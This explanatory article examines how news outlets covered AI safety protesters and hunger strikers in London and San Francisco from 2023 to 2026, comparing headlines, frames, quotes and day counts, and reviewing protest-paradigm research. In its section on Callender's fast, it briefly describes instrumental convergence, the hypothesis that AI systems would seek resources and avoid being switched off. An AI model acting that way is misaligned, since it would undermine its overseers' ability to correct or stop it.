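# Media portrayal of AI safety protesters and hunger strikers

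## Who are the AI safety protesters, and how does a protest become news?

AI safety protesters march, picket, block doors or go without food to pressure companies to slow or stop developing very powerful AI. The protests began in 2023 and were tiny. Two people came to the first British protest of the campaign group PauseAI, according to a local London newspaper (Foot, 2026, *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*). By late 2026, marches in London drew hundreds. Journalists have presented the protesters as a curiosity, as subjects of human-interest stories, as a doomsday cult, as a danger, and at times as the people who saw a risk early.

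AI safety protesters are a minority even among people who worry about AI. Most of the others have taken jobs in AI companies, government or think tanks and argued for caution from there. *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, from the AI policy newsletter Transformer, contrasts this "inside game" with the newer street campaigns. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American sister organisation, has explained the small crowds by saying that people who truly understand the issue "tend to not like protesting".

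### What they are afraid of

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that equals or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. Existential risk from AI is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The protesters believe that companies racing to build AGI will reach superintelligence soon afterwards, with no reliable way to control it.

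Prominent researchers and company heads have voiced the same fear. In March 2023 more than 1,000 technology leaders and experts, including Elon Musk, signed an open letter asking for a pause in AI development, as Morgan (2026) recounts in an article on the San Francisco protesters for the magazine UnHerd. That May the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about the technology. Weeks later the chief executives of Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged a risk of extinction on a par with pandemics or nuclear war. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reports that Hinton also signed a call to ban the development of superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%.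 IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) links this warning to a protest outside Downing Street.

Experts disagree about how likely these dangers are and what form they would take, and the company heads who signed the 2023 statement kept building AI. But a reporter who presents the fear as the belief of a few protesters leaves out that some experts and company heads have expressed it too.

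### The groups

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, according to Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*. The group wants a temporary pause on training the most powerful general AI systems. It protests only within the law, and its code of conduct forbids violence. It has many local chapters and a separate American organisation, PauseAI US, led by Elmore. Joseph Miller, an AI safety researcher, leads the British branch. PauseAI lobbies as well as marches, and *One year of PauseAI UK* credits the British branch with an open letter that 63 British politicians signed.

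Stop AI came out of a quarrel over tactics in PauseAI, where Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter wanted to use civil disobedience. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. The two men founded Stop AI in San Francisco in 2024. In a 2025 proposal, the group called on governments to ban AGI permanently and to destroy every existing general-purpose model as capable as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. It also promised never to turn violent and to condemn anyone who does. Its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices and accepted arrest for it. Neither founder has belonged to the group since 2025, when Kirchner disappeared. The current leaders talk more than the founders did about surveillance, autonomous weapons and lost jobs.

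Stop the AI Race is a series of marches and rallies in San Francisco organised by Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher. Its main demand is that the head of each leading AI company publicly promise to stop developing frontier models (the most capable ones) if every other company credibly does the same. In *Michael Trazzi's quick takes*, Trazzi also announced a march to get the city's mayor and supervisors to declare an "AI Emergency" and enforce a pause within San Francisco. He quotes an estimate by the blogger Scott Alexander that about half the participants come from the AI safety community and half from groups like those that oppose data centres.

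Pull the Plug, a British group, has broader concerns. Its founders are Harry Atkinson, who used to edit stories for films, and Frieda Lurken, who had helped to found the climate group Extinction Rebellion. They set it up at the end of 2025, Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports. Pull the Plug's web page *Let People Control AI* lists misinformation, surveillance, copyright and the environmental cost of data centres among the group's concerns. The group wants the government to fund citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people advised by experts would make binding decisions about AI. It describes itself as non-violent but is willing to disrupt events. In September 2026, a member stood up at a London event and halted a panel discussion, according to the Turkish news agency Anadolu's *Londra'daki yapay zeka etkinliğinde "yapay zeka insanlardan çalıyor" eylemi*. She spoke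 about the 10% chance of extinction and, almost immediately afterwards, about data centres and drought.

When PauseAI and Pull the Plug march together, a reporter can write about human extinction or about stolen illustrations, and either story will accurately reflect what some of the marchers said. Headline writers often use "anti-AI" to cover everyone, a label both groups reject.

Articles about AI activism often mention a fifth organisation, ControlAI, alongside these four. It lobbies legislators and buys advertising but does not hold demonstrations, as Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* explains. Transformer is a useful source on all the groups, but it has a stake in the subject because the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the March 2023 letter, funds its publisher. The newsletter discloses this funding. The institute is also PauseAI's largest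 single funder, according to Goldman.

### The actions

These are the main actions from 2023 to December 2026 that brought out reporters. Goldman, Morgan and Transformer supply most of the earlier dates.

- **May 2023, Brussels.** PauseAI holds its first protest, outside Microsoft's lobbying office.
- **21 October 2024, San Francisco.** Stop AI calls a sit-in at OpenAI's entrance gate, for reasons an organiser gives in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024).
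- **February 2025, San Francisco.** Police arrest three Stop AI protesters who have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices.
- **September 2025, San Francisco and London.** Reichstadter fasts outside Anthropic, and Trazzi outside Google DeepMind.
- **November 2025, San Francisco.** An investigator for Stop AI's public defender walks on stage and serves OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a subpoena.
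- **28 February 2026, London.** PauseAI and Pull the Plug march past the offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind.
- **21 March 2026, San Francisco.** Stop the AI Race marches on Anthropic, OpenAI and Musk's company xAI.
- **15 September 2026, London.** PauseAI UK protests at the gates of Downing Street.
- **17 September 2026, San Francisco.** Stop the AI Race rallies outside the Dreamforce technology conference, the subject of Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*.
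- **20 October 2026, across the United States.** A coalition including Stop the AI Race stages a walkout, announced in Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, with a rally at OpenAI that features in KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026).
- **21 November 2026, London.** PauseAI marches from the BBC to Downing Street, as described in Anadolu's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*.
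- **5 December 2026, London.** Pull the Plug leads the March Against the Machines over the same ground.

Reporters have also sought out the groups after events that none of them staged. After the attempted firebombing of Altman's home in April 2026, for example, PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the attack and said that the suspect had never been a member.

### From the pavement to the page

Two decisions turn a protest into news. An editor decides whether to report it at all, and then a reporter decides how.

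Newsrooms learn of protests through press releases, social media posts, news agency copy or reporters who happen to be nearby. Editors have room for only a few of the protests they hear about, and they tend to prefer those that are large, new or disruptive, that happen close to the office, or that fit a story already running. Selection bias is the resulting tendency to report some protests and ignore others. "Bias" here has its statistical sense of an unrepresentative sample, which editors can produce without ill will.

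PauseAI UK's history gives a rough illustration. When the branch went to Downing Street in September 2026, it had been asking the government for much the same thing for three years. By then, Foot reports, stories about rogue AI agents hacking companies and warnings of extinction were already prominent, and tens of thousands of people had signed up within days. "It is all over the news," Miller said. Such a change in the surrounding news can be enough to get a protest covered, even if its demand is old. A chronology compiled from press reports, like the one above, has the same bias because it omits pickets that no one wrote about.

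Once a news outlet has selected a protest for coverage, the reporter chooses whom to quote, which crowd size to report and what goes in the first paragraph. Someone else may pick the photograph and write the headline. Description bias is distortion in how the outlet describes the protest. Showing it requires something to check the article against, such as a video, the group's own statement or a second reporter's account, and not just a dislike of the article's tone.

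Two reports of the London march of 5 December 2026 differ on who organised it. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, an article for a small AI news site, names Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug as joint organisers, but the headline mentions only Extinction Rebellion. Murden (2026), in *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech*, a report for the left-wing paper Socialist Worker, names Pull the Plug as the organiser. Pull the Plug had announced that it would lead the march and that anyone was welcome to join. On this evidence, the headline on Mills's article names only the group with the smaller role. Extinction Rebellion is also better known and has a reputation for breaking the law, so someone who read only the headline would get a rather different impression of the march.

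Other differences between reports are harmless. Anadolu reported hundreds of people at PauseAI's march two weeks earlier and Mills reported around 1,000, but both figures are consistent with a crowd of 900.

### Frames

A frame is the angle of a report: what it selects, stresses and leaves out, and so what the event seems to be about. Suppose that fifty people stand outside an AI company's office for two hours. A few wear robot costumes, a nurse makes a speech about her daughter, and at the end they hand in a letter asking the company to stop training larger models. Here are two invented headlines for that event:

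- "Robots block the pavement as AI protest hits lunch hour"
- "'I want my daughter to grow up': the nurse taking on an AI giant"

Both headlines are true, but the first presents the event as street theatre and a nuisance, and the second as one mother's fight. Neither mentions what the letter asked for. A third headline, "Protesters ask AI company to halt training of larger models", would have included the request but nothing about who the protesters were.

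The nurse's headline uses a human-interest frame, which presents an event through one person's life, feelings or suffering. A real example is *The people fighting back against an AI future*, an October 2026 feature in the magazine Huck. It opens with Laiba Rehman, an astrophysics student who wanted to cure death, came to believe that AI might end humanity within two years, and put her degree on hold to volunteer for PauseAI. "I do cry about it a few times a week," she says. The article turns to jobs, artists and electricity only after several paragraphs about her.

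Every news report has a frame, because no reporter can include everything, so a frame is not proof of bias. A human-interest frame may make readers sympathize with a protester, or it may turn an argument about technology into a story about the protester's state of mind. Which happens depends on the rest of the article, and above all on whether it explains the protesters' reasons.

The comparisons here draw on individual reports, mostly in English. They can show that two reporters covered the same march differently, but not how most reporters covered the protests, and they provide very little evidence about the press outside Britain and the United States. Measuring how common each frame is would require a content analysis, in which researchers collect every article on the protests from a fixed set of outlets and dates. They then use the same written rules to record who gets quoted in each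 article, whether the demands appear, and whether arrests come before them.

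## How were the hunger strikes reported?

On 1 September 2025, Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI, set up a folding chair and a chalkboard outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco and began a fast that lasted 30 days. Michaël Trazzi began a hunger strike later that week outside Google DeepMind in London, where Denys Sheremet joined him. Trazzi fainted and ended his strike after about a week on the advice of two doctors.

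The three men fasting at two sites got a fair amount of press. Morgan lists Business Insider, Futurism and The Verge among the outlets that covered the fasts. Trazzi, announcing a documentary in *The hunger strike to stop the AI race*, added The Telegraph and Sky News.

### What reporters get from a fast

A hunger strike gives editors a reason to run the story again even when nothing else has happened, because the number of days without food rises every morning, whereas a march is usually over before anyone reads about it. At the technology site Futurism, Wilkins introduced Reichstadter in *Anti-AI Activist on Day Three of Hunger Strike Outside Anthropic's Headquarters*, then interviewed him for *Anti-AGI Protester Now on Day Nine of Hunger Strike*. Business Insider's *The threat of 'superhuman' AI has sparked hunger strikes* (2025) marked the end of his first week. The local news site SFGATE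 put his second week in a headline, *At $183B San Francisco tech company, man's hunger strike enters second week*. Reichstadter chalked the number of days on his board, and a photographer for The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* photographed him changing it.

A hunger strike also has physical effects that reporters can see. On the eighth day, according to SFGATE, Reichstadter sat hunched in a rollator (a wheeled walking frame with a seat) and drank from a bottle of water that a construction worker in Anthropic's building had given him. On the ninth, Wilkins explained that his body had entered ketosis, in which it burns fat for lack of food. Readers can see from these details that the man believes AI is dangerous, though not whether he is right. That belief is hard to show in an article about someone who held a placard for an hour.

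Reichstadter wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asking him to stop developing the technology and do what he could to stop the global race, or else come out and explain why he would not. He told Business Insider that he would sit outside "waiting for his answer". The lack of a reply kept the story open because Reichstadter was going without food while he waited, whereas a company's silence usually gives reporters less to write about.

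Finally, the 2025 reports mostly did not say outright that a hunger striker may die, although Wilkins described the fast as a way for Reichstadter to embody the mortal threat he sees in AI companies. By contrast, *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026), an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local, starts with a 22-year-old on his tenth day without food, and the first words Pho quotes from him are about his risk of dying.

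### One fast, several stories

Reporters who wrote about Reichstadter during the same two weeks described him differently and turned to different people for views on AI. The table compares five of their articles, including *Man Goes on Hunger Strike in San Francisco* (Zhou, 2025), from The Epoch Times.

| Report | Label for Reichstadter | People and documents cited on AI | Reply from Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
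| Wilkins, day three | "Anti-AI activist" | Unnamed scholars who think AGI is decades away; Kim Crawley, founder of StopGenAI | None mentioned |
| Business Insider | "Activist", "founder of Stop AI" | Geoffrey Hinton, Elon Musk, Amodei | No immediate reply |
| Wilkins, day nine | "Anti-AGI protester" | Amodei; Anthropic co-founder Benjamin Mann | None mentioned |
| Zhou | "Man", former jewelry business owner | Musk, OpenAI, the scientist Gary Marcus | None mentioned |
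| The San Francisco Standard | "Hunger striker", "activist" | Hinton; the 2023 statement on extinction risk | No public response |

None of the labels is hostile, but headlines misstated Reichstadter's demand. The Standard described the strikers in its headline as "calling for an end to AI", and Zhou's headline had Reichstadter calling for a stop to AI development. He opposed the race to build general, superhuman systems, and he told Business Insider that "great things could be done with very limited systems". Futurism called him an "anti-AI activist" in a headline on day three, but by day nine, after Wilkins had spoken to him, it used the more accurate "anti-AGI protester".

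Shortened versions of Trazzi's demand left out more. He wanted Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, to say publicly that the company would release no more frontier models if the other leading companies also stopped. Business Insider quotes him saying this near the end of its article, but the summary at the top and the caption under Trazzi's photograph both describe the two men as demanding that AI companies halt development. The San Francisco Standard kept Trazzi's condition but also attributed it to Reichstadter, who had called for Anthropic to stop immediately, whatever anyone else did.

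The condition answers the most obvious objection, which is that if DeepMind stopped alone, its rivals would carry on and probably overtake it. A promise to stop once everyone else does would require little of DeepMind unless the others agreed. Someone who read only the summary would think Trazzi had overlooked this objection, when he had designed his demand to address it.

Futurism's first article oddly omits Reichstadter's warning that very powerful AI "threatens to destroy life on Earth". Wilkins based the article on Reichstadter's online statement, *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned*, and quotes a sentence from before the warning and one from after it. The first says experts are warning that the companies' race puts people's lives and well-being at risk, and the second is about where that race is leading.

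Wilkins follows these quotations with "Indeed" and a paragraph on scholars who think that AGI is probably decades away, if it ever comes, and that talk of a race is a campaign by technology companies to keep investors, frighten regulators and win defence contracts. Reichstadter believes something close to the opposite, and is afraid because he thinks the companies may succeed in building AGI. The rest of the article is largely about Crawley, whose group supports people who have lost income to generative AI. So a fast against human extinction came across as another protest against big technology companies and the threat they pose to jobs. The day-nine interview corrected this impression. In it, Reichstadter says that systems more capable than humans would be "an entirely new class of danger" and that no company has a practical plan for controlling them.

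In London, Trazzi's statement, *Hunger strike 2 this time in front of DeepMind*, takes whole sentences from Reichstadter's, including the one about experts, lives and loved ones. Sheremet used a lightly altered version of that sentence. Futurism quoted it as Reichstadter's, and The San Francisco Standard quoted it as Trazzi's. Neither reporter did anything wrong, but someone who read both reports could think the two strikers had reached the same words separately, when they were working from one text.

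### The body, the family and the argument

Most of these articles reported the strikers' arguments about AI, even though a hunger strike lends itself to human-interest coverage of their physical condition. Zhou spends one clause on electrolytes and vitamins and nearly all the rest of the article on AI. In it, Reichstadter argues that if a company releases a model able to design biological weapons, someone will get round the safeguards. Alongside this argument, Zhou cites a report in which Anthropic said that criminals had used its model Claude in hacking and extortion against 17 organisations. Zhou also cites Marcus, the only named sceptic in the five articles, who says that today's AI works too badly to outwit people but that a future system might. SFGATE went straight from the rollator to biological weapons and the idea that AI could gradually displace people from governments and other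 institutions.

The San Francisco Standard published the most intimate of the articles. Its reporters visited Reichstadter on a Friday and again the next morning, when he made a video call to Sheremet, a younger hunger striker in London. Reichstadter coached him on nutrition and told him the Bible story in which Abraham bargains with God to spare Sodom if ten righteous people live there. He said he hoped to find ten people of integrity at Anthropic, an appeal to the consciences of the company's staff. Further down, the Standard lists his three demands and points out that Amodei signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

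The five articles barely mention his family. Futurism calls him a father of two, and the Standard quotes him saying that Anthropic puts his children's lives at risk. None includes an interview with a relative.

Other reports conveyed a view of the protesters through framing. Gadget Review's *Protesters Target Anthropic and Google DeepMind*, whose full headline describes the men as "literally starving themselves", opens with "Imagine being so terrified of artificial intelligence that you're willing to starve yourself". It presents the protesters' terror before addressing whether they have good reason for it. Morgan's opening scene is gentler and has touches of pity, but it is less reliable.

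It describes Reichstadter on the first day of the fast as "alone in the shadow" of a ten-storey building and looking "almost frail". He had eaten dinner the night before, and Morgan says the two made contact only in the months after the fast. Whatever the source for the scene, the description of him as frail fits a later stage of the fast.

With Anthropic silent, reporters used Amodei's earlier statements to represent its side, and their choices changed what the fast seemed to be about. Business Insider and Gadget Review both included his prediction that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, a serious warning about a different danger from the one Reichstadter was protesting. The San Francisco Standard included the extinction statement, which bears directly on Reichstadter's complaint because it shows that Amodei had acknowledged the risk.

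By the following spring, the fast had become background in coverage of a later protest. A Futurism article on the San Francisco march of March 2026 correctly recalls that "a daring hunger strike" had failed to pause the development of Claude. Trazzi judged the London fast by other results, including press coverage and support from DeepMind employees.

### Fasts for other causes

Reporters covering hunger strikes unrelated to AI dwell on the strikers' physical condition. In 2016 five people in San Francisco fasted to protest against police shootings and demand the police chief's removal. KQED's *San Francisco hunger strike against police violence* (2016) quotes one of them, Edwin Lindo, on how weak the group was getting, and mentions that he had briefly fainted on the second day. When another striker went to hospital on the fourteenth day, ABC7 News headlined its report *San Francisco hunger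 strike takes toll on health of one protester* (2016). In WBHM's *Mental health workers go on hunger strike, demanding better pay and benefits*, a striking employee of the health company Kaiser Permanente has chills and wonders whether she is in ketosis, and the nurse checking on her says it is a little early for that.

The reports on Reichstadter seem restrained about his health compared with these. The larger difference is that reporters covering the other strikes could write about an exchange between two sides, whose positions could shift from one day to the next. San Francisco's mayor said that the strikers had a right to protest but that he would not dismiss the chief, and the chief said that he would not resign. A Kaiser executive called the strike "very disturbing to us" and said that management was eager to return to the bargaining table.

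Anthropic and DeepMind gave reporters nothing like this. A mayor has voters and an employer needs its staff back at work, but neither AI company had any obvious need to deal with a stranger protesting outside. Reporters were left to cover the striker, his reasons and the number of days he had fasted. Three reports on two other fasts are too few to establish how the press generally treats hunger strikes, but they suggest that the attention to Reichstadter's body was not unique to coverage of AI protesters.

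### Elliot Callender and the eight conditions

Reichstadter fasted again in September 2026, at San Francisco City Hall. On 23 November Elliot Callender began a hunger strike outside Anthropic. He was protesting recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which an AI system improves itself and each new version is better at making the next improvement.

Rob Thubron, who posts as midian182 on the technology site TechSpot, covered both the 2025 fasts and this one. He put the tag "WTF?!" on the first article, *Activists launch hunger strikes outside DeepMind and Anthropic offices*. He began the second, *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026), by saying that many people worry about RSI and that "their concerns are understandable". This fast was as extreme as the earlier ones, but the fear behind it seemed less odd to him.

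By 2026, reporters covering the hunger strikes could cite Anthropic's own warnings about AI. Davis (2026), in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* for the technology site Gizmodo, reports that Anthropic had told investors earlier that month that its technology had passed a threshold requiring precautions against recursive self-improvement (RSI). TechSpot observes that Anthropic's prospectus for selling shares to the public warned of the same outcome that Callender wanted the company to warn about on its products. Fourteen months earlier, Futurism had cited unnamed scholars who said AGI was decades away.

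Callender's demands got plenty of space as well. He listed eight conditions and said that he would stop if any one of them came about. According to TechSpot, they were:

- Anthropic puts a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products.
- Anthropic halts all AI research, development and training, and spends at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty.
- Governments ratify a treaty that halts AI research, development and training.
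- California or the federal government uses executive powers to halt RSI within the country.
- Callender decides that his time would be better spent on something else, such as improving human cognition.
- Someone produces a credible new framework for understanding how agents make decisions.
- Civil infrastructure collapses for more than 72 hours.
- His health falls below limits that he has set for himself.

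Meeting any one of the conditions would have ended the fast, so Anthropic could have ended it with a warning label, a much smaller request than shutting down its research. Davis presents the warning, the halt and the lobbying money as a set of demands without explaining that one would be enough, so Callender seems to be asking for all three. Davis does separately mention two of the conditions that have nothing to do with Anthropic.

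The two writers also differ in how well they explain his reasoning. Callender wanted the warning to cover instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would find many of the same steps useful, such as gaining resources or avoiding being switched off. TechSpot explains this correctly in a sentence. Davis describes it as the idea that AI can accomplish its goals in unanticipated ways, which is a different worry. A reader cannot tell from Davis's description why Callender expects danger even from a system that nobody gave a harmful goal.

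The demands took up more of these articles than they had in 2025, but a list of eight conditions, one of them the collapse of civil infrastructure, is unusual for a protester to publish and would attract reporters anyway. I see no similar increase in coverage of the arguments, because Zhou and The San Francisco Standard had explained Reichstadter's at least as fully the year before.

 

Pho instead asks whether the AI safety movement is ready for drastic measures, and uses Callender's fast as an example in a discussion of tactics. The article's standfirst contrasts the urgency of the movement's warnings with its reluctance to take such measures. Tactics are a fair subject for a local reporter, and this approach treats the protesters as people making strategic choices. It also shifts attention from whether they are right about RSI to whether their actions match their warnings.

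Pho's report is the latest on the strike. On 2 December 2026, Callender was on his tenth day and still outside Anthropic. Davis had asked the company for comment the week before and did not immediately receive a reply.

### Which figures fit together?

Reports available on 27 November 2026 gave different counts of Callender's days without food. Ferreira (2026), in *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*, published by the technology site Tom's Hardware, reported that he was on his third day, as did TechSpot. Davis reported that he was on his fifth. Counting back from each report to the start date it implies shows which reports agree.

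| Report | Day of the fast | Date | Implied first day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business Insider, on Reichstadter | 7 | 7 September 2025 | 1 September |
| SFGATE, on Reichstadter | 8 | 9 September 2025 | 2 September |
| Zhou, on Reichstadter | 9 | 10 September 2025 (date of photograph) | 2 September |
| Ferreira and TechSpot, on Callender | 3 | 27 November 2026 | 25 November |
| Davis, on Callender | 5 | 27 November 2026 | 23 November |
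| Pho, on Callender | 10 | 2 December 2026 | 23 November |

Davis correctly counted the days of Callender's hunger strike from Callender's own daily posts, which began on 23 November. His count matches a post from Thanksgiving, 26 November, marked day four, and a Mission Local photograph of a sign reading "day 8" on 30 November.

The third day was therefore 25 November, and the reports that gave it as the current day were two days behind. TechSpot's text is more precise than its headline, because it attributes Callender's remarks to an update on his third day. It also links to an item dated 26 November on a site called 88Z AI. InternetUA's *Активіст третій день голодує біля Anthropic, вимагаючи попередити про ризики ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian report, cites the same site as its source and still put Callender on day three late on 28 November, when he was on day six. Davis had found the story through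 Tom's Hardware but got the day count from the protester.

The start dates given for Reichstadter's fast are only a day apart, and there may be no error. Someone who calls 1 September "day one" reaches day nine on 9 September, while someone who counts completed days reaches eight. The letter could also have caused confusion, because Zhou dates it to 2 September and The San Francisco Standard says he delivered it on the first day of the protest. The first of September was Labor Day, a public holiday, so he may have started on the Monday and delivered the letter on the Tuesday. The end of the fast is also uncertain by a day, since Davis gives its length as 30 days but links to an article whose web address contains the words "31 days without food".

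The cryptocurrency news site Decrypt gave his age as 56, but Business Insider, Zhou, The San Francisco Standard and Morgan, all of whom had spoken to him, gave it as 45. Eulerpool's *Dramatic Hunger Strike Against Uncontrolled AI Development* (2025), on a financial data site, also gives 56, but two sites with the same number are weak evidence against four interviews.

Some reports drew on others. Thubron's 2025 article cites Business Insider as its source for what Reichstadter said. Gadget Review describes the diet in the same words as Business Insider, "water, electrolytes, and multivitamins," and includes the same prediction about jobs. The number of outlets covering a protest can therefore overstate how many reporters looked into it.

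Reporters disagreed about Reichstadter's tie to Stop AI because it had just changed. Wilkins wrote on day three that he was fasting as part of the group, and Business Insider called him its founder. Morgan later reported that he had left in August 2025, during internal disputes and before the fast began. If Morgan has the date right, Wilkins was wrong to describe him as fasting with the group, though it was still accurate to call him a founder. Futurism credited the photograph in its day-nine article partly to Stop AI, which suggests that the group was still helping to publicise him. Whether he still belonged to Stop AI became more important that November, when the other founder disappeared and reporters started asking who its members were.

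Zhou and Morgan also disagree about when he came to San Francisco. Zhou writes that he moved there in 2022 to warn people about AI, while Morgan writes that he first arrived in 2024. Morgan's date fits better with the rest of his activism. In April 2022 he was fasting over climate change in Miami, that June he occupied a bridge in Washington for 28 hours over abortion rights, and in 2024 he helped found Stop AI.

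Changing the meaning of a remark can do more harm than getting an age wrong, and three outlets changed the meaning of one by Callender. Beneath its headline, Tom's Hardware quoted him as saying that it would be "bad press for Anthropic if I had to go 40+ days", meaning that a long fast would embarrass the company. In the headline, he "threatens to go 40+ days". TechSpot turned the remark into a claim about endurance, reporting that he could go without food for 40 days or more. The Ukrainian outlet InternetUA made him seem protective of Anthropic, reporting that he did not want to take more radical action lasting over 40 days because he wanted to spare the company bad publicity.

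## Why do reports of marches dwell on costumes, chants and personal stories?

A reporter at a march can see the costumes, hear the chants and talk to whoever is standing nearby. It takes longer to find out why the marchers want a company to stop training larger models, and longer still to explain it to readers. Researchers use the term "protest paradigm" for the recurring tendency of news reports to stress protesters' looks, disruption and oddity over their arguments. Reports of the 2026 AI marches fit this pattern only in part, because they describe plenty of puppets and chants but rarely mention police or disorder.

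### Where the idea comes from

Joseph Chan and Chin-Chuan Lee introduced the idea of the "protest paradigm" in 1984, in a case study of civil protests in Hong Kong. They took the word "paradigm" from the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn and used it to mean journalists' shared sense of "where to look (and where not to look)". In *Troublemakers in the Streets?*, a doctoral thesis on British protest coverage, Gruber (2021) traces the full phrase to *The manufacture of ‘public opinion’ by reporters* by McLeod and Hertog (1992).

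McLeod and Hertog studied three anarchist protests in Minneapolis and St Paul in the late 1980s. At one, protesters picketed Pillsbury, the owner of Burger King, over cheap Brazilian beef that they linked to rainforest destruction. The researchers compared local newspapers and television stations with alternative publications such as Fifth Estate. According to *Social protestors also face bias from media* (1994), an article in the University of Delaware's magazine Messenger, mainstream reporters often described how protesters looked, made claims about public opinion without any polls, and asked police and bystanders to comment. Bystanders make poor judges of a protest because sympathisers may join in, and reporters then count them as protesters.

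By 1999 McLeod and Hertog had expanded the pattern to five features, which McLeod (2007), in *News Coverage and Social Protest*, sets out:

- Reporters tell the protest as a crime story, a riot or a carnival, and less often as a debate.
- They rely on officials, and so tell the story from the point of view of people in power.
- They use bystanders, broken laws and broken social norms to suggest that the public disapproves.
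- They leave out the reasons for the protest, which makes it look pointless or irrational.
- They exaggerate the threat, or dwell on traffic jams and the cost of policing.

McLeod and Hertog also named some of the stock stories. The "carnival" and "freak show" stories present the protest as an odd spectacle. The "romper room" story, which shares its name with an American children's television programme, presents the protesters as naive. These three are the most relevant to AI marches, which have given reporters few crimes to write about.

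Gruber attributes the pattern mainly to how newsrooms work. Reporters have tight deadlines and far more information than they can use, so they fit new events to plots that have worked before. Editors may then want the article shorter or more graphic. Danielle Kilgo, who studies protest coverage, makes a similar point in *Honestly, everything is not burning*, a 2020 interview with the Columbia Journalism Review. When news is breaking, she says, reporters turn to the police chief or the mayor, and if they word something differently, an editor may change it back.

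Other researchers attribute this coverage more to power than to habit. They argue that news companies protect the existing order because they depend on advertisers and officials. Giving reporters more time should lead to fuller and fairer articles if habit is the main cause, but make little difference if power is.

### What the tests found

*Protests, Media Coverage, and a Hierarchy of Social Struggle* (Kilgo and Harlow, 2019) analysed protest articles from sixteen American newspapers. Kilgo told CJR that the study covered the protests of 2017 and looked for four frames. An article could contain several frames, so the shares of articles containing each one add up to more than 100%.

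| Frame | What it stresses | Share of coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Spectacle | Drama, sensation and individuals | About 50% |
| Riot | Damage, fires and blocked roads | 43% |
| Confrontation | Arrests and other clashes | About 25% |
| Debate | Grievances, demands and aims | 22% |

Newspapers treated protests against anti-Black racism and for Indigenous rights more harshly than protests about immigrants' rights, health or the environment. Nobody was marching against AI companies in 2017, so the study applies to such marches only by analogy. A demand to regulate an industry looks most like an environmental cause, so the coverage would probably be fairly gentle.

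McLeod and Hertog expected coverage to be harsher when a group wants more extreme change or uses more militant tactics. Their theory gives a less clear prediction for PauseAI, because the group keeps within the law but wants some of the world's richest companies to stop their main line of work.

In Hong Kong, coverage of protests varied considerably with the tactics used. Francis Lee's *Triggering the Protest Paradigm* (2014) analysed 1,767 reports published in four newspapers between 2001 and 2012. Only about 10% mentioned violence, arrests, damage or disruption in the headline or first paragraph, and on average about half the people quoted were protesters. Protesters had a larger share of the quotes in reports of marches and a smaller share in reports of radical tactics, which also included more critical comments from outsiders. Lee counted hunger strikes as radical, along with labour strikes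 and burning objects, yet the reporters who covered Guido Reichstadter's fast outside Anthropic reported his arguments at length.

Lee's factors, including tactics, topic, newspaper and date, together accounted for about 17% of the variation in protesters' share of the quotes and less than 5% of the variation in whether disruption came at the top of the article.

Gruber reviewed 52 studies of the paradigm and found that 32 supported it, 12 supported it in part and 8 contradicted it. Some of the disagreement arises because researchers have no agreed threshold for deciding whether coverage fits the paradigm. Two teams studied coverage of the "Day Without Immigrants" marches of 1 May 2006 and reached opposite conclusions. McLeod read 33 news stories, columns and editorials, plus nine letters, in the Los Angeles Times and concluded that the paper had largely avoided the paradigm, because it let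 marchers speak and did not treat them as a menace. The other team concluded that the paradigm still held, because the coverage was mostly about events and tactics and said little about the marchers' legislative goals. McLeod also noticed this gap but gave it less weight.

Gruber's own study covered 27,496 articles about domestic protests published in eight national British newspapers between 1992 and 2017. A steady majority contained frames that undermined the protesters. A growing number also contained frames that supported them, sometimes in the same article. An article can therefore mock a march in one paragraph and take it seriously in the next, which a single label for the whole article would not show.

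### One London march, two accounts

In its press release for the London march of 28 February 2026, PauseAI (2026) made one demand, that the heads of leading AI companies publicly support a pause in developing advanced AI as a first step towards binding international regulation. Two writers who attended produced very different articles. One was for Transformer, and the other was *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march* (Evans, 2026), a column for the conservative magazine The Spectator.

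| | Transformer | Evans |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, tells the crowd that people with different concerns all want to slow down | A joke about automation taking over, then a rally led by "a charismatic young woman in a leather skirt" |
| People quoted | Organisers from both groups, a lecturer, a musician, two illustrators, a man with a master's degree in computational intelligence | Unnamed speakers, chanting marchers, a security guard |
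| Demands | Binding citizens' assemblies; a pause in frontier AI development | "Binding new regulations", without details |
| Concerns | Extinction, autonomous weapons, data centres, stolen artwork, corporate power, frivolous uses such as memes, weaker thinking skills | Killer robots, personal data, attention spans, energy, extinction |
| Disruption | A brief halt to traffic | A slowed bus, three blocked lanes, a trapped ambulance |
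| Reply from the companies | None | None |

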